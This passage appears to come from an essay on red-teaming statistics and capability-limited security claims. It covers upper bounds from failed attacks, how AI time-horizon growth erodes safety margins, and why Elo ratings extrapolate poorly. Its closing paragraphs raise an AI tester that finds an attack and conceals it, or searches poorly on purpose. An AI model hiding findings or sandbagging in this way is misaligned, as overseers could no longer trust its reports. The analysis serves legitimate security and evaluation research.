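(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

If p were above about 1%, a run of 300 failures would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 1%. After n failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n.

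| Independent tries without a success | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A limit of 1% per try still allows an attacker who can make 100 tries up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To hold the risk from 100 tries to 1%, the company would need a limit of about 0.01% per try, which would require some 30,000 tests in which the attack fails.

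The tries must also be independent, and attacks by the same tester rarely are. If three testers each try one idea 100 times with small changes, the company has in effect tested three attacks rather than 300. After three independent failures, the upper limit is 63%.

A larger problem is that the limit applies only to attackers like those who took part. The calculation would be sound if the company drew its testers at random from everyone who might attack it, but nobody can draw that sample, and it would be out of date as soon as someone released a better model. A defence can hold up for years against ordinary opponents and still lose to a specialist, as KataGo did. It can also withstand a shallow search, such as local best response, and still have flaws.

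A failed search is evidence about the testers as well as the defence, so it is more useful if the company records their skill, time and access. A later reader can compare a new attacker with "five experts failed over 400 hours, with full access to the code", but not with "we found no problems". The company can also plant a few flaws to see whether the testers find them. Testers who miss half the planted flaws have probably missed others, though finding all of them shows only that they can find the kinds of flaw the company knew how to plant.

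### How long a margin lasts

Suppose the best AI models that criminals can use have a time horizon of 25 hours at hacking, and the company's testers can manage tasks of 100 hours. The company has a fourfold margin. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's finding that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A margin of m then lasts

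3.6 × log₂(m) months.

A fourfold margin is two doublings, so it lasts 7.2 months. If the company measured the attackers on December 1, its claim should expire early in July. The 7.2 months start at the measurement, so a month spent on testing leaves about six.

| Margin | Lasts, if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lasts, if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.8 months |
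| 4 times | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 24 months | 12 months |

The last column shows what would happen if the pace of progress doubled again. This assumption has some support. Mother Jones reports METR's very rough estimate that AI development at Anthropic is already twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models.

A defender needs to know both the doubling time and the horizons, and the doubling time is the more reliable estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable, and one plausible kind of error could make them 2.3 times too high or too low. If the criminals' model had a horizon 2.3 times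 longer than the company thought, and the company was right about its testers, the fourfold margin would run out in under three months.

For the strongest models, the uncertainty can be larger than the margin. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 13. A model that solves nearly every task in a test could be slightly or vastly better than the test requires. By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November it added much longer tasks.

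A fourfold margin also isn't a fixed amount of ability. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a company's margin lies between 2 and 30 minutes, it represents very little difference in ability.

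These figures may also exaggerate the danger. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task AI can handle in real work, which is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports this. In October the company's agents completed about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, whereas METR's November report put the best public models at up to 27 hours on its own tasks. In real research work, the attackers in the example would probably handle only tasks much shorter than 25 hours.

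A defender probably should not take much comfort from this. Breaking into a computer resembles METR's tasks more than research does, because an intruder can see at once whether an attempt worked. Even the research figure had doubled from 23% in March. METR's horizons are also for public models, while the agent that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had not released. If private models have twice the horizon of public ones, a fourfold margin has already shrunk to twofold by the time the public measurements appear.

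The claim should therefore lapse on a set date at the latest, and sooner if a new model, a new tool or a change to the defence undermines it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as a document that its owners maintain until they take the system out of service. Keeping it current takes frequent testing. OpenAI notes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can now improve models without major new training runs. It has built automated tests to keep up, and experts still carry out slower, deeper ones.

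### Predicting stronger attackers from weaker ones

A defender might hope to do without strong testers by watching how results change as weak testers improve, and extending the trend. Chess has a well-known method for this. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a rating based on results against other rated players. A player who is d points above an opponent should score, on average,

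1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. Equal players score 50%. A gap of 400 points predicts a score of 91%, and 800 points predicts 99%. Two players who have never met can have a predicted result, as long as both have played others.

If the company's 300 failed tests mean that the testers' success rate is below 1%, the defence is at least about 800 points above the testers. The formula then gives the highest success rate that a stronger attacker could have without contradicting the tests.

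| Attacker's rating above the testers | Highest success rate consistent with the tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 400 | 9% |
| 800 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 91% |

Even if the formula is exactly right, the company learns almost nothing about an attacker 800 points stronger from 300 failures by weak testers. Because the testers never succeeded, the results only put an upper limit on their success rate, and the company has no trend to extend to stronger attackers. To get a trend, the company has to weaken the defence or strengthen the testers until some attacks succeed.

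The formula also assumes that a single number captures each player's strength. Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest counterexample. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three will have the same rating, and the formula will predict an even contest between any two of them, even though one always beats the other. The program that beat KataGo in 97% of games should be rated about 600 points above KataGo according to the formula, but its losses to amateurs would put it thousands of points below KataGo.

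Ratings predict results well when new opponents play much like the old ones. An attacker trained against one particular defence plays differently, and the attack it has found does not appear in any record of ordinary contests. A high rating is therefore reasonable evidence that a defence will withstand a stronger attacker of the usual kind, but poor evidence that it will withstand one trained specifically against it.

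### When the attacker is better than every tester

Capability-limited evaluation has advantages over the other responses to an incomplete list of attacks. A company can start this week, without a mathematical model of its network or a proof about its software. Good testers try attacks the company never listed, and each success reveals a flaw the company can repair. The resulting claim is modest enough to be true. A recent test by much stronger attackers is probably the best evidence available for a defence that faces ordinary criminals using last year's models.

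The objection is that the method fails when the defender most needs it, which is when the attacker is more capable than every available tester. Nobody can then carry out the test, and the company can't fix this by hiring more testers of the same ability. For example, a capability-limited claim for HAWK, based on the experts who reviewed it, would have been useless against Mythos Preview.

One reply is that defenders can use AI testers too. If a company tests its payment system with a model as strong as any the criminals have, its testing keeps pace with the attackers, and the limit of human ability stops mattering. HAWK also supports this reply, since the people whose model broke it reported the flaw to its designers.

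The reply assumes that defenders have models as strong as the attackers' in time to use them. Developers of the strongest systems meet this condition for attacks by outsiders, but a port company that relies on public models may not. The tester must also be good at deciding what to test. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models seem much better at attacking a system somebody has pointed them to than at choosing which systems need testing. People would still have to make that choice, and they could overlook the supplier that both the port and the depot depend on.

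The tester has to be "trusted" because the company cannot directly check a report that the tester found no attack. When the tester does find an attack, it can demonstrate it, and the company can check the result without trusting the tester. A tester that reports finding nothing may have searched thoroughly, searched badly, or found an attack and kept quiet. The company's claim of safety rests on these reports of finding nothing, so it is only as good as the company's reasons for believing that the tester tried.

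Reasons to trust a tester's honesty are easiest to find for older and weaker models, because people have studied them for longer and can follow their work more easily. But such a tester is again less capable than the model it stands in for. If the company uses its strongest model instead, it can't yet vouch for the tester's honesty. The problem is worst for a developer worried about the strongest model itself, because the only equally capable tester is another copy of that model.
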